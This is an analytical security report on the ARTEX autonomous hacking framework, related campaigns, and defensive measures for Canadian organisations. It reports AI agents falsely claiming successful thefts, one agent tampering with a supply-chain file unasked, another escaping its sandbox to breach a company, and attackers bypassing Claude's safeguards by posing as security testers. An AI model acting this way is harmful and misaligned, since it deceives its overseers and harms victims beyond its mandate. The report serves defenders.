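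The third campaign, against cryptocurrency services, made no money. Over four days the agents worked on 292 objectives, reported 230 security findings and exchanged 400,791 messages. Some reported that they had cashed out, but the operator's wallet was empty and had no transactions. The services had returned "success" in response to a request, and the agents took this as proof that money had moved, although software could have checked whether it had.

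The same campaign is the clearest evidence that people do not always choose the targets. According to Spider's Web, the operator let the system look for further victims itself after the first attempts brought in nothing. IT-Online reports that the agents needed no further prompting after the initial goals, so the accounts differ slightly on how much the operator intervened. During this search, one agent found a credential for the storage that another cryptocurrency service used to distribute its iPhone apps. It altered a file there and checked that the change had worked, though nobody had told it to attempt a supply chain compromise. The original file was later back in place, and Check Point found no sign that the operator had profited.

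The 400,791 messages over four days averaged about 70 a minute. Nobody can read that much, so the operator could at best have supervised the agents through summaries, and some of the agents' reports were false.

People stepped in when a model refused to help. Operators had set up American models on three of the ten installations, and Check Point saw safeguards take effect only with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The operator in that case then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

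Ten databases are a small sample, and they come from people who failed to secure their own servers. Most of these campaigns were opportunistic and financially motivated. A state-aligned group with a specific target has more reason to watch its agents closely, and CrowdStrike's account of Vapor Panda suggests that at least one does.

### The requests that reached Amazon's decoys

Amazon also learned about the attackers through MadPot, its network of decoy servers, some of which imitate services that give access to language models. From 3 October to 5 November, ARTEX agents mistook these decoys for real services and sent them requests. Models retain nothing between requests, so each request has to include the agent's instructions and a record of its work so far. Amazon could read both, as Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains.

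In the largest campaign, agents stole companies' keys for paid AI models, tested them, and pooled the working ones to pay for more searching. Some attackers may pay much less than Check Point's estimate because their victims are billed instead.

The operators told the agents which countries to work through and in what order, to put companies' live systems ahead of personal projects, and to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. Some instructions also ruled out targets in mainland China and government domains. The operators made these decisions about targets in advance and did not have to be present when an agent applied them.

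Amazon concluded from the records that such frameworks now sustain operations with minimal human intervention. However, Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that Amazon could not verify every outcome the agents had recorded. This is a serious limitation because the results are only the agents' own account, and Check Point found invented successes. The captured instructions are still good evidence of what people asked for.

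In a case Amazon described on 3 December, another decoy provided better evidence of an agent adapting as it went. The decoy offered visitors a list of software tools with no public documentation, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). Within 348 milliseconds of reading the list, the intruder picked the tool that supplied fake cloud credentials. It then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, and tried five ways of removing the planted data, changing its method after each failure.

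About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one, and the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed strategy. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) reports that Amazon argued a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and would probably have made a typing error. A fixed script could have matched the pace but could not have used tools its author didn't know about. Even so, Amazon had only moderate confidence that the intruder was autonomous. The case also gives no evidence of who deployed the agent or why.

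### Choosing targets, setting aims and supervising

The Cyber Centre wrote in October that people still pick the targets, decide the purpose of an attack and supervise it. The claim that people decide the purpose is the best supported. In each of these campaigns where investigators saw the instructions, a person had decided that the agents should look for certificates, game accounts, money or keys.

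The claim that people choose the targets holds for most of the evidence, but not all of it. The cryptocurrency operator left part of the choice to the agents, and in another incident nobody chose the target. A researcher was running ARTEX on test exercises when the agent escaped its isolated environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for software developers. The agent obtained customer data, which the researcher says they deleted. WorkOS called the contact unintended.

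Human supervision varied most. Vapor Panda's operator gave directions at important moments, while the certificate thief occasionally asked about progress. The Cyber Centre's wording is accurate only if "supervise" covers both. Defenders should therefore not rely on attackers' working hours or caution to slow an intrusion.

### The 2025 espionage case and what followed

Reports of AI doing most of an intrusion go back to November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a China-linked group had used its Claude Code tool that September against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic said AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation and that the group had succeeded in a "small number of cases", according to The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input*. People set the objectives, reviewed the output and intervened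 at key decisions. They got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

Independent researchers disputed the report because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces others can use to look for the same intruder. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) notes that only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the activity. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the company's account.

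The percentage is also hard to interpret. If software sends a thousand requests and a person makes five decisions, the software has done more than 99 per cent of the work by count, but the campaign may have depended on those five decisions.

Better evidence came from Mexico, where one person used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Investigators recovered a forensic record of the attack. Gadget's *AI hacking has crossed over* counts 5,317 commands executed by AI in 34 sessions, or about 156 per session. Claude Code generated and ran about three-quarters of the commands that controlled the compromised computers. GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data and identified the next targets. The record makes the kind of attack Anthropic described much easier to believe, though it cannot confirm Anthropic's account of the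 earlier campaign.

Attackers in both cases depended on commercial models whose makers could monitor them and cut off their access. ARTEX gave attackers a free, ready-made framework without that dependence. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) still described agentic attacks as early experiments, found that people controlled objectives, targeting and deployment, and said Microsoft had "not yet observed" such use at scale. By November, Microsoft had named six groups that had added ARTEX to their tools.

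### A real change or ordinary automation

Those who see a real change point to the labour involved in an attack, rather than to new techniques. Google's researchers consider the current use of these frameworks unsophisticated but effective, and still call it a "paradigm shift" towards intrusions at machine speed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argued on 25 November that attackers, including criminals with few resources, were now carrying out these once-theoretical attacks at scale.

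In one of Microsoft's cases, an agent began by searching public code for leaked secrets and was taking data from a victim's cloud vault five minutes later. A person doing this by hand has to recognise what a secret opens, try it, look around inside and decide what is worth taking. The certificate thief's agents did this kind of work at ten businesses for two weeks, while the operator did little more than ask for updates.

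The same facts can also support a sceptical view. Attackers automated scanning and password guessing long before language models existed, and ARTEX's victims had familiar security weaknesses, such as weak passwords and missing access checks. Microsoft wrote that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques", as Help Net Security reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed that agentic frameworks interact with almost everything they find, which sounds more like brute force than judgement. A stolen credential and a list of customers would have been enough for the ConnectWise sweep, and nobody has shown that AI helped to steal the credential.

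Huntress took a sceptical view in July 2026, writing that "AI isn't changing the game". It had investigated an intruder who used an AI-written script to map a company's network but otherwise followed a familiar routine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack*. The remark applies less to ARTEX, because a person ran the intrusion Huntress investigated and AI only supplied some code.

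Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Check Point and Huntress all sell security services. A frightening new threat helps sell them, but so does telling customers that a vendor's existing product already stops it, so commercial interest alone doesn't show whether these companies overstate or understate the threat.

Each reading fits some of the cases. The evidence of a real change is good for Check Point's certificate campaign and for the intruder in Amazon's decoy, where agents kept working through obstacles they had not been scripted to handle. The evidence is weak for the ConnectWise sweep, which ordinary automation would explain just as well. That sweep is the best-documented part of the campaign the Cyber Centre built its warning around, although the warning's main claim has other support.

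When a defender has closed one way in, a script usually moves on to the next organisation on its list, but an agent instructed to get into that particular organisation looks for another way in.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The most useful evidence would be an agent's records matched minute by minute with a victim's logs. For ConnectWise, that would mean publishing the planner's instructions from the hours around the sweep, if anyone has them. They would show whether the decision to go through the list came from a model or a person, and whether anyone intervened when a sign-in failed.

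Signs that a model wrote some of the code are weaker evidence. Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* reports that, in a November 2025 attack on a cloud account, the security company Sysdig found an installation script that referred to a nonexistent code repository, an error typical of language models. This suggests that a model wrote the script but does not show that a model decided to run it.

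Authorised testers could test the argument about labour directly by attacking the same practice networks with ARTEX and with conventional tools, then counting the break-ins and the hours of human work. If novices using ARTEX got as far as experts using conventional tools, the sceptical reading would be hard to defend. If ARTEX only found the same openings sooner, "automation" would describe it more accurately.

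Victims can contribute only limited evidence about whether an attacker used AI. In the incidents that Check Point had analysed earlier in 2026, attackers' errors or AI providers' monitoring revealed AI's role, and the victims' own controls never did, according to Metro Libre's *Un solo ciberdelincuente hackea 9 agencias gubernamentales*. The evidence from October came from open databases and misdirected requests, both of which attackers can avoid in future. An organisation writing up an incident should therefore record what it can see, such as the order and timing of the intruder's actions and what changed after a failure, and leave open whether AI was involved unless it has evidence beyond the attack's speed.

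## Judging how exposed a Canadian organisation is

The October bulletin contained no evidence that anyone had used these tools against Canadians. On 21 November 2026, however, the Cyber Centre reported that servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organisations in multiple sectors for several months and were still doing so. ARTEX had been public for less than four months by then, so the targeting must have begun soon after its release.

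The Cyber Centre has not attributed this activity to anyone, and it does not say how many organisations or which sectors were involved. It also cautions that being targeted does not mean being compromised. For example, a company has been targeted but not compromised if a server tries its login page, fails and moves on. The Canadian government has not linked the intrusions it later found in federal networks to ARTEX or any other named tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Canada Detects Suspected AI-Enabled Intrusions in Government Networks*.

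The Cyber Centre notifies Canadian organisations when it learns that someone is targeting them. An organisation that gets a notice should check for an intrusion at once. Not getting one is weak reassurance, because the Cyber Centre may not see an attack or be able to identify the owner of the targeted system. It advises every organisation with internet-facing applications, databases or cloud services to assume that the activity could affect it. That includes nearly every employer in the country, so the advice doesn't help each one decide how much to do this month.

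### What the 46 per cent measures

The Cyber Centre is tracking several AI-enabled attack tools besides ARTEX, including CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. About 46 per cent of the infrastructure it found running such tools worldwide was associated with ARTEX, 28 per cent with CyberStrikeAI, 14 per cent with PentAGI and the rest with other tools.

These are shares of infrastructure, not of attacks or victims, and one busy server can do more harm than many idle ones. The Vanguard USA reports that CrowdStrike traced Vapor Panda's attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries to a single ARTEX controller that was active for 11 days. The shares also leave out conventional attack tools, so they don't show how much cybercrime involves AI. Because they are global, they can't be used to tell which tools attackers favour against Canada.

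The Cyber Centre gave no total, so 46 per cent could mean hundreds of servers or thousands. It also didn't explain how it counts a server that runs two tools. Such servers are fairly common; Censys, which scans the internet, found CyberStrikeAI on 70 ARTEX servers. A tool that is easy to recognise from outside will also tend to get a larger share than one that is easy to hide.

Even with these limits, the figures are a good reason not to prepare for ARTEX alone, because more than half of the infrastructure was associated with something else.

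### How far ARTEX has spread

ARTEX came out in late July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Its developer, known as Autumn-27, had already written ScopeSentry, a widely used Chinese program for finding an organisation's systems and scanning them for weaknesses. On 7 October, CrowdStrike reported that someone had used ARTEX against South Korean banks. The next day, the developer closed the source code and said the tool was meant for authorised testing.

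By then users had made more than 12,000 copies, each of which works without the original. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants by 24 November and saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, a month after the withdrawal.

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of ARTEX in November and began selling access to a commercial version, ARTEX Pro, though Help Net Security notes that Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”* reports that ThreatBook offers it alongside an enterprise edition of CyberStrikeAI. ThreatBook therefore sells versions of the two most common tools in the Cyber Centre's count and has a commercial reason to keep improving them.

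Many people who copy code never run it, so the 12,000 copies can't be counted as 12,000 users. Researchers get a better estimate by counting consoles, the web pages from which operators control ARTEX. Censys reported on 5 November that 1,465 servers had a console exposed to the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting. Identical neighbouring servers probably belong to one operator or come from one supplier of ready-made machines, so counting each one separately would inflate the total. Excluding the two blocks leaves about 815 deployments that look distinct.

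A week later, the FBI gave a figure of over 1,600 exposed consoles. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* credits the figure to Check Point, which found 1,608 live consoles at about the same time as Censys made its count. The fair comparison is with Censys's full count of 1,465, not the reduced count, which is about half the FBI's figure. A gap of 10 per cent is unsurprising when two companies scan separately. If Check Point's total includes the two blocks left out of Censys's reduced count, removing them would leave about 960.

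Check Point also identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point, IT-Online reports. More than a third were no longer publicly reachable when it checked, which suggests that a blocklist of ARTEX addresses would soon be out of date.

The number of attackers could be higher or lower than any of these counts. Authorised testers may run some of the exposed consoles, as Silas Cutler of Censys pointed out, according to UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*. ARTEX also works without a public console, so the scans will miss careful operators. Censys found that 155 of the servers also ran something else it classes as a threat. This hints at bad intent but doesn't prove it, because that class includes ScopeSentry, which a legitimate tester might well use with ARTEX.

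### Thieves and state groups

In late September and early October 2026, someone used ARTEX to steal personal data from South Korean financial firms. The FBI estimates that about 67,000 people were affected. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 and Yegaram Savings Bank 40,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, so these two firms account for nearly all of them. According to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, Kookmin Bank reported only 119, and at least nine banks had disclosed attacks or been named in local reports as targets.

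The attacker got in through minor systems, entering one bank through a service where brokers check the progress of loan applications and another through a system that supports employees working on mobile devices. The FBI sees the same pattern more widely and says ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps and old services that nobody has retired. A bank that had tested only its main banking site would have learned little about its exposure to this attack.

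CrowdStrike believes with moderate confidence that the thief was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It bases this on the Chinese origin of ARTEX and on prompts written in Chinese. The prompts are the better evidence, since anyone could download ARTEX. The thief had also asked Anthropic's Claude where to sell stolen Korean data, which supports the financial motive.

State groups have also adopted the tool. Of the six groups Microsoft named in November, it places Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon in China and ties Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet to North Korea. The other two are Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. Infosecurity Magazine describes Storm-3358 as linked to China, while Infobae, citing The Register, describes it as financially motivated and operating from Cambodia. Both descriptions could be true, but it would be wrong to call all six state groups.

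Salt Typhoon should interest Canadian telecommunications companies most. The White House said in December 2024 that the group had compromised at least eight American providers, where it stole call records and intercepted some people's calls and texts. Microsoft's list shows that the group now has ARTEX, but not which victims, if any, it has used the tool against.

Vapor Panda's choice of victims looks like traditional espionage. It targeted foreign ministries on several continents, 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear power, and telecommunications providers in three countries. A Canadian organisation doing similar work has reason to expect an attacker who targets it specifically. Most others are more likely to face someone like the bank thief, who attacks whatever systems are exposed.

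CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with a few days of the month left. Some of that rise may come from CrowdStrike getting better at recognising these attacks.

### The September warning on industrial control systems

The Cyber Centre's September 2026 warning was about a different use of AI, in which attackers used it to find and attack industrial control systems reachable from the internet. The Cyber Centre later said the campaign had affected critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

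SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that American agencies had listed the same six sectors on 19 August. The two countries were therefore probably describing one campaign. The targets were Siemens S7 programmable logic controllers, small computers that run equipment such as pumps. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers used AI to write scripts that looked like legitimate monitoring tools. The AI had a smaller role than ARTEX does, because it supplied code and was not reported to be directing the attack.

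The agencies believed the attackers were mainly studying the equipment to prepare for later disruption, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. The Cyber Centre's word "affected" could suggest more damage than that. The American warning concerned installations in the United States, and the Cyber Centre has given no figure for Canadian ones.

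Incidents that did not involve AI give Canadian operators a better reason to worry. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (October 2025) reported several at Canadian facilities with internet-accessible controls. Somebody changed the water pressure at one facility and affected service to a community, according to CityNews' *Canada’s Cyber Centre warns of hacktivists targeting water, energy systems* (2025). Others set off false alarms at an oil and gas company and changed the temperature and humidity in a farm's grain silo. The Cyber Centre blamed activists seeking attention, who may pick victims simply because they can reach their systems. People were already finding such victims without AI, though AI makes the search easier.

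Owners of such equipment are also hard to warn. Censys counted about 134,000 exposed industrial control hosts worldwide in early 2026, roughly 70 per cent of them on consumer and mobile networks, according to Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). Many connect through cellular modems at remote sites, so public records list the phone company rather than the operator. The Cyber Centre's promise to notify targeted organisations is therefore least useful to these operators, even though they may have the greatest need for a warning.

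### Four areas to check

An organisation can turn most of the Cyber Centre's October list of common ways in, together with the concern about operational technology, into four questions:

| Area | Question | Answer that makes the warning urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing systems | What can anyone on the internet reach, including portals for staff and partners? | Nobody has a full list, or something on it no longer gets updates |
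| Suppliers with access | Which outside firms and applications can get in, and what can each one change? | One can read all mail or create administrators, and nobody reviews its access |
| Weak accounts | Which accounts need only a password? | An administrator or remote-access account does |
| Operational technology | Can anyone reach the control equipment from outside, including through a contractor's connection? | Yes, or only the contractor knows |

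Three good answers don't make up for a bad one, because an intruder needs only one way in. "We don't know" should count as a bad answer, and so should an answer without current evidence, such as one based on a two-year-old list of systems.

The next question is where each opening leads. Microsoft recommends working out, before an agent does, what an intruder could reach from an exposed system or with a stolen credential. An old event-registration page on its own server can wait a few weeks, unless that server also holds a password for the customer database.

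An organisation's sector matters less than managers might hope. The FBI's list of sectors attacked with ARTEX since August includes finance, defence, healthcare, manufacturing and law. Organisations whose work interests a foreign government have more reason to treat the warning as urgent, but others are still exposed to thieves whose software tries to break into everything it finds.

### A small firm on cloud services

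Suppose a 12-person accounting firm keeps its mail and files in Microsoft 365 and pays a local company to manage its computers. It has little or no operational technology and few internet-facing systems of its own, and Microsoft patches the servers that hold its mail. The firm should still ask about any old office server that staff use from home and about the portal where clients upload tax documents.

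A firm of this size is probably most exposed through its suppliers. The ConnectWise intruders used a backup application's stolen credentials to try to enter the tenants of the application's customers. The firm may have such an application without knowing it, because the company that manages its computers installed it. The owner can find out by asking that company for a list of every application with access to the tenant and what each can do. If the company can't produce the list within a few days, that is also a reason for concern.

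The firm should check its passwords next. UA.News reports that many ARTEX attacks relied on weak or known passwords and missing multi-factor authentication. If the owner's account is also the administrator account and needs only a password, the firm should fix that the same day. Until both matters are in order, the warning is urgent even for a small firm, because an intruder could take every client's tax records. After that, the firm can deal with the rest of the bulletin at an ordinary pace.

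### A water utility

Suppose a municipal water utility serving 20,000 people has two remote pumping stations connected by cellular modem, a contractor who logs in to adjust the controllers, and one employee who looks after all the computers. John Watters of the security company iCounter told SC Media that utilities often have a single person covering everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers, and that another advisory will not change that.

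The utility should start with the pumping stations. An intruder in the accounting firm's tenant might still need time to gain privileged access, but anyone who finds a control screen that needs no login can take control immediately. Fast detection helps little in that case, so the utility has to take the screen off the public internet. Its own records may not show that the screen is there. American agencies warned that owners may not realise a contractor's remote access has exposed their equipment, so the employee should ask both the contractor and the phone company what can be reached from the internet.

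Utilities can secure exposed systems quickly once somebody tells them about the problem. In October 2024, Censys found almost 400 control screens for American water facilities open to anyone with a web browser. According to IT Brew's *A cybersecurity firm uncovered hundreds of exposed national water facilities* (2025), the company hosting them showed little interest, so Censys reported the problem to the Environmental Protection Agency. Owners had secured 24 per cent of the systems within nine days, and fewer than 6 per cent were still exposed the following May.

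The utility's billing portal and office email need the same checks as the accounting firm's systems, and the utility also needs to check whether a clerk's computer can connect to the pump controllers. If it can, a stolen office password could lead to a loss of water pressure, and the utility should count that password as part of its operational technology risk.

The utility may not be legally required to do any of this. The Cyber Centre noted in 2025 that regulation in the water sector often does not cover cyber security, and the new federal law on critical cyber systems does not cover water. The town council that owns the utility may therefore be the only body able to ask for the list of exposed equipment.

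## Protecting accounts and limiting what applications can reach

The Cyber Centre's first three measures cover how people sign in, what each account can do, and which outside applications have access. Strong sign-in protects people's accounts very well but doesn't apply to software. The ConnectWise attack therefore mainly supports limiting access and reviewing applications.

### Why a hardware key resists phishing and a texted code does not

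Almost any second proof of identity will stop an intruder who has only guessed a password. Some methods work better than others when the intruder tricks the user into helping.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Defending against adversary-in-the-middle threats*, from October 2025, describes the usual method. An employee follows an emailed link to a fake login page, which relays everything to the real service. The employee enters a password and then the second proof that the real service requires. The service sends back a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a browser signed in. The fake page copies this cookie, and the intruder uses it to enter the account without another prompt.

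A texted code fails against a fake login page because the service can't tell who typed the code or on which page. An approval prompt fails because the employee is trying to sign in, so they expect the prompt and tap "yes". Some prompts make the user enter a number shown on the login page, but the fake page can show that number too. Criminals can also intercept text messages or hijack a phone number by having it moved to their own SIM card. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Steps for effectively deploying multi-factor authentication (MFA)* therefore recommends texted codes only for low-risk logins.

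A hardware key ties the proof of identity to the website's address. When someone registers the key with a service, the device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys for that address, keeps the private one and gives the service the public one. At each sign-in, the service sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature. The browser gives the device the address of the site being visited. On a fake site, the device finds no key for that address and cannot sign, even if the employee is fooled. A passkey works the same way but is stored on a phone or computer, where the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN.

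The Cyber Centre analysed more than 100 phishing campaigns of this kind against Microsoft Entra ID accounts between 2023 and early 2025. In 91 per cent of them, the attackers sent emails from an organisation they had already broken into, and 77 per cent of those organisations were Canadian. Telling staff to distrust strangers does little to help when the email comes from a regular supplier.

Among federal bodies and critical infrastructure partners, the share of cases in which attackers captured a full session fell from 17.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2023 to 6.1 per cent in mid-2025. The fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because these appear to be running totals and the earlier figure would match just four successes in 23 cases. Rules that admit only registered devices also blocked more of the attempts (58 per cent by mid-2025) than multi-factor authentication and all other rules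 together (36 per cent), so the case for hardware keys rests mostly on how they work rather than on these figures.

### Choosing a method and closing the gaps

The October bulletin calls for phishing-resistant sign-in on administrator, remote-access and other important accounts, while the 2025 guidance calls for it on every account. It makes sense to start with the bulletin's shorter list, but the other accounts need the same protection because an intruder can use any clerk's mailbox to send convincing phishing emails to the organisation's contacts.

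Hardware keys suit administrators and people without a work phone, but each person needs a spare in case they lose a key and get locked out. Passkeys on existing phones and laptops are cheaper, but some sync between a person's devices through an Apple or Google account, so they are only as safe as that account. Registered devices are a useful addition, though they are awkward for contractors and staff who use their own computers. Gerke reports in *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* that Microsoft is letting people register a passkey without first setting up another second factor, so new employees may soon be able to skip the weaker methods.

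Hardware keys most commonly fail because the account also accepts a weaker backup method. If the login page has a "try another way" link that leads to a texted code, a fake page can steer the employee there and bypass the key. The Cyber Centre therefore tells organisations to remove weaker backup methods from administrator accounts. Exempting executives who find the key inconvenient creates a similar weakness, because they are often valuable targets.

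Other failures happen outside the login page. Malware on an employee's computer can copy the session cookie after a genuine sign-in. A caller who claims to have lost a key may persuade the help desk to register a new one. In May, Microsoft (2026) described how a group it calls Storm-2949 used social engineering to obtain particular users' credentials and then broke into the victim's cloud systems. A hardware key also doesn't stop an employee from typing a password into a fake page. The thief can then try that password on an old web portal or remote-access system that requires only a password.

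Administrators have a particular reason to act quickly, because someone could now send them a fake fault notice containing true facts about their tenant. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026) reports that a flaw in a Microsoft monitoring service let attackers read the email addresses of tenants' technical contacts and details of the tenants' set-up. The flaw was present from 23 July and went unnoticed until 9 November. Microsoft has not disclosed how many tenants were affected. It recommends phishing-resistant sign-in for any of those contacts who hold privileged roles.

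Someone should test the measure by trying to sign in to an administrator account with a password and a texted code, which should fail. The organisation should also be able to list every sign-in method registered to each important account, and every exception with its reason and end date. Even 98 per cent coverage is inadequate if the remaining 2 per cent includes an administrator.

### Why the second factor never reaches software

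Microsoft's *Conditional Access for workload identities* states that applications cannot perform multi-factor authentication and have to store their credentials somewhere. A backup program that runs overnight, for example, cannot touch a hardware key. The document adds that there is often no formal process for creating and retiring applications, so an application may keep its access long after its project has ended.

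Hardware keys for staff could not have protected ConnectWise's customers, but stronger sign-in might have helped at ConnectWise itself. Its chief technology officer, David Raissipour, told Kovar that the company had known that a couple of credentials in its test environment lacked two-factor authentication, which it now requires there too. Nobody has linked those credentials to the theft.

Once an intruder holds an application's credential, the damage depends mostly on what the customer has allowed that application to do.

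### Limiting users and service accounts

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its work requires. This limits what an intruder can do with a stolen account, though it doesn't keep intruders out.

The easiest step for accounts used by people is to separate administration from daily work, so that the account someone uses to open email attachments can't also change the tenant's settings. The next step is to assign narrower roles, since someone who resets passwords doesn't need to be a global administrator.

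A stricter option is just-in-time access, which Microsoft also recommended after the monitoring-service flaw. Administrators request the powerful role when they need it, perhaps giving a reason and touching a hardware key, and lose it after an hour or two. An intruder who steals an account while the role is inactive has to activate it first, which adds an obstacle and leaves a record that can trigger an alert. Activation also delays administrators, which matters most when the sign-in system itself is failing. Organisations therefore usually keep one or two emergency administrator accounts, with the hardware keys in a safe and an alert on any use.

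Service accounts, which programs use to do their work, are harder to limit. Installers often request broad permissions so that the installation succeeds, and few people go back to reduce them. Someone has to compare the permissions a program has with those it has used over several months, then remove the unused ones. This can cause failures months later if, for example, a program needs a permission only to export tax data once a year.

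Application credentials also need care, because ARTEX agents have searched public code for leaked secrets. CISA, the American government's civilian cyber security agency, advises organisations to replace the application secrets they control at least every 30 days (*Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)*, 2025). Replacement disables secrets that have leaked but that nobody has used yet, though a 30-day schedule won't stop an intruder who needs only three hours. *Stop Service Principal Sprawl in Entra ID with PowerShell* (Bertram, 2026) recommends letting the old and new credentials overlap so that the program keeps running, then retiring the old one. A hurried administrator can easily forget to retire it, which leaves the tenant with two working secrets.

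The Cyber Centre and its allies call for strict access controls on an organisation's own AI agents. An agent that can read all of a company's mail deserves at least as much scrutiny as a backup program with the same permission.

Good evidence of least privilege includes the names of all permanent administrators, an owner for every service account, and examples of recently removed rights. Gerke describes a new Microsoft feature that reports daily on differences between intended and actual permissions. The feature doesn't assess whether the intended permissions are sensible, so if a firm meant to let its backup product change the directory, the report won't flag it.

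### Reviewing outside applications

Compass Security (2026), which tests Microsoft tenants for its clients, finds applications from other organisations in the vast majority of them, often with extensive permissions. A review should start with those that hold application permissions, which let them work with no user present, rather than those that act only on behalf of a signed-in user.

1. **List every application with access.** Include those that an outside IT provider installed and those that nobody uses. ConnectWise told its partners to check even dormant connections from the SkyKick days.
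2. **Give each one an owner.** The owner should know what the application does and what would stop if somebody switched it off. Bertram argues that one owner is not enough, which makes sense because people leave.
3. **Read its permissions.** Compass Security's free assessment tool sorts about 80 of them into three levels, shown in the table below.
4. **Check its credentials.** The supplier usually keeps the main credential in its own tenant, where the customer can't see or replace it. Occasionally somebody adds another to the application's identity in the customer's tenant. Microsoft's administration portal does not show these, so the reviewer needs a tool that does.
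5. **Find out when it last signed in.** Compass Security's tool marks applications with no activity for 180 days. An unused application is still a risk, because its credential may still work.
6. **Remove or restrict it.** Disable an unwanted application first, wait to see whether anything breaks, and then delete it. If the firm needs the application, ask the supplier whether it can work with fewer permissions.

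| Level | What the application could do | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Probably take over the whole tenant | Remove it unless the supplier can justify the permission in writing |
| High | Reach mail, files or sensitive settings | Keep it only for a current need, with alerts |
| Medium | Read calendars, chats or similar data | Confirm that somebody still uses it |

The levels are Compass Security's, and the responses are only a starting point.

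Permissions to change other applications are easy to underestimate. In a demonstration, Compass Security started with an outside application that had no administrator role but could edit other applications. It used that access to add a credential to a more powerful internal application, sign in as that application, and create a global administrator. A reviewer who checked only for administrator roles would have approved the outside application. Microsoft offers a lock that stops others from adding credentials to an application in this way, and firms should use it on their own powerful applications.

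After a review, an organization needs a rule for new applications, or the list will grow again. The simplest rule is that staff can't approve outside applications themselves, and whoever does approve one records its owner and the reason for each permission. This delays people who want to try a new scheduling tool, so the approver needs to answer within a day or two.

ConnectWise's backup product would have passed most reviews because it had an obvious purpose, worked every night and needed wide access to do its job. CISA's 2025 advisory concerned a similar product, Commvault's Metallic. Intruders may have obtained its secrets for customers' Microsoft 365 tenants about 17 months before the ConnectWise attack. A review reduces the number of suppliers that could cause this kind of damage, but it can't make the remaining ones safe. It can lead to useful questions for them, such as whether a backup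 supplier could use one application for nightly copying and another, normally disabled, for restoring files. The credential in constant use could then read but not change anything.

A dated list with a decision for each application is proof that the review was done. If the reviewer removes nothing in a first review, someone should check how thorough it was.

### Sign-in restrictions and alerts

The ConnectWise sweep came from unfamiliar addresses, but ConnectWise's customers couldn't have used Microsoft's sign-in rules to restrict the backup service to its usual ones. Microsoft sells this kind of restriction as part of Conditional Access, but only for applications that an organisation has registered for use in its own tenant. It excludes third-party applications that serve many tenants, such as the backup service.

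Some suppliers let customers register the application themselves and hold its secret. The customer can then limit the addresses the application can sign in from, but has to buy an extra licence, keep the supplier's address list up to date and replace the secret regularly. The rule also has to name the application directly, because Microsoft does not enforce a rule assigned to a group that contains the application. A report-only mode shows which sign-ins a rule would block, and it is worth using before the rule is enforced because a mistyped address could stop a nightly backup.

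Organizations have to rely on alerts for most outside applications. The most important events to flag are someone adding a credential to any application and any user or application gaining an administrator role. Both are rare in a small tenant, so they shouldn't trigger too many alerts. Microsoft Defender already has an alert for an application that makes itself global administrator, according to Tom's Hardware. CISA also advises treating departures from an application's regular login schedule as suspicious.

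An alert would probably have arrived too late to stop the five-minute takeover that Huntress observed, but it could have cut the intruder's access from weeks to hours. An administrator can test the alerts by adding a credential to a harmless test application on a Saturday night and checking whether anyone responds.

### A firm whose backup supplier is compromised

Suppose a 60-person engineering firm uses a cloud backup application that can read and write the firm's mail and change its directory. On Saturday morning the supplier announces that somebody stole the application's credential and began using it on Thursday. The supplier has already cancelled the credential.

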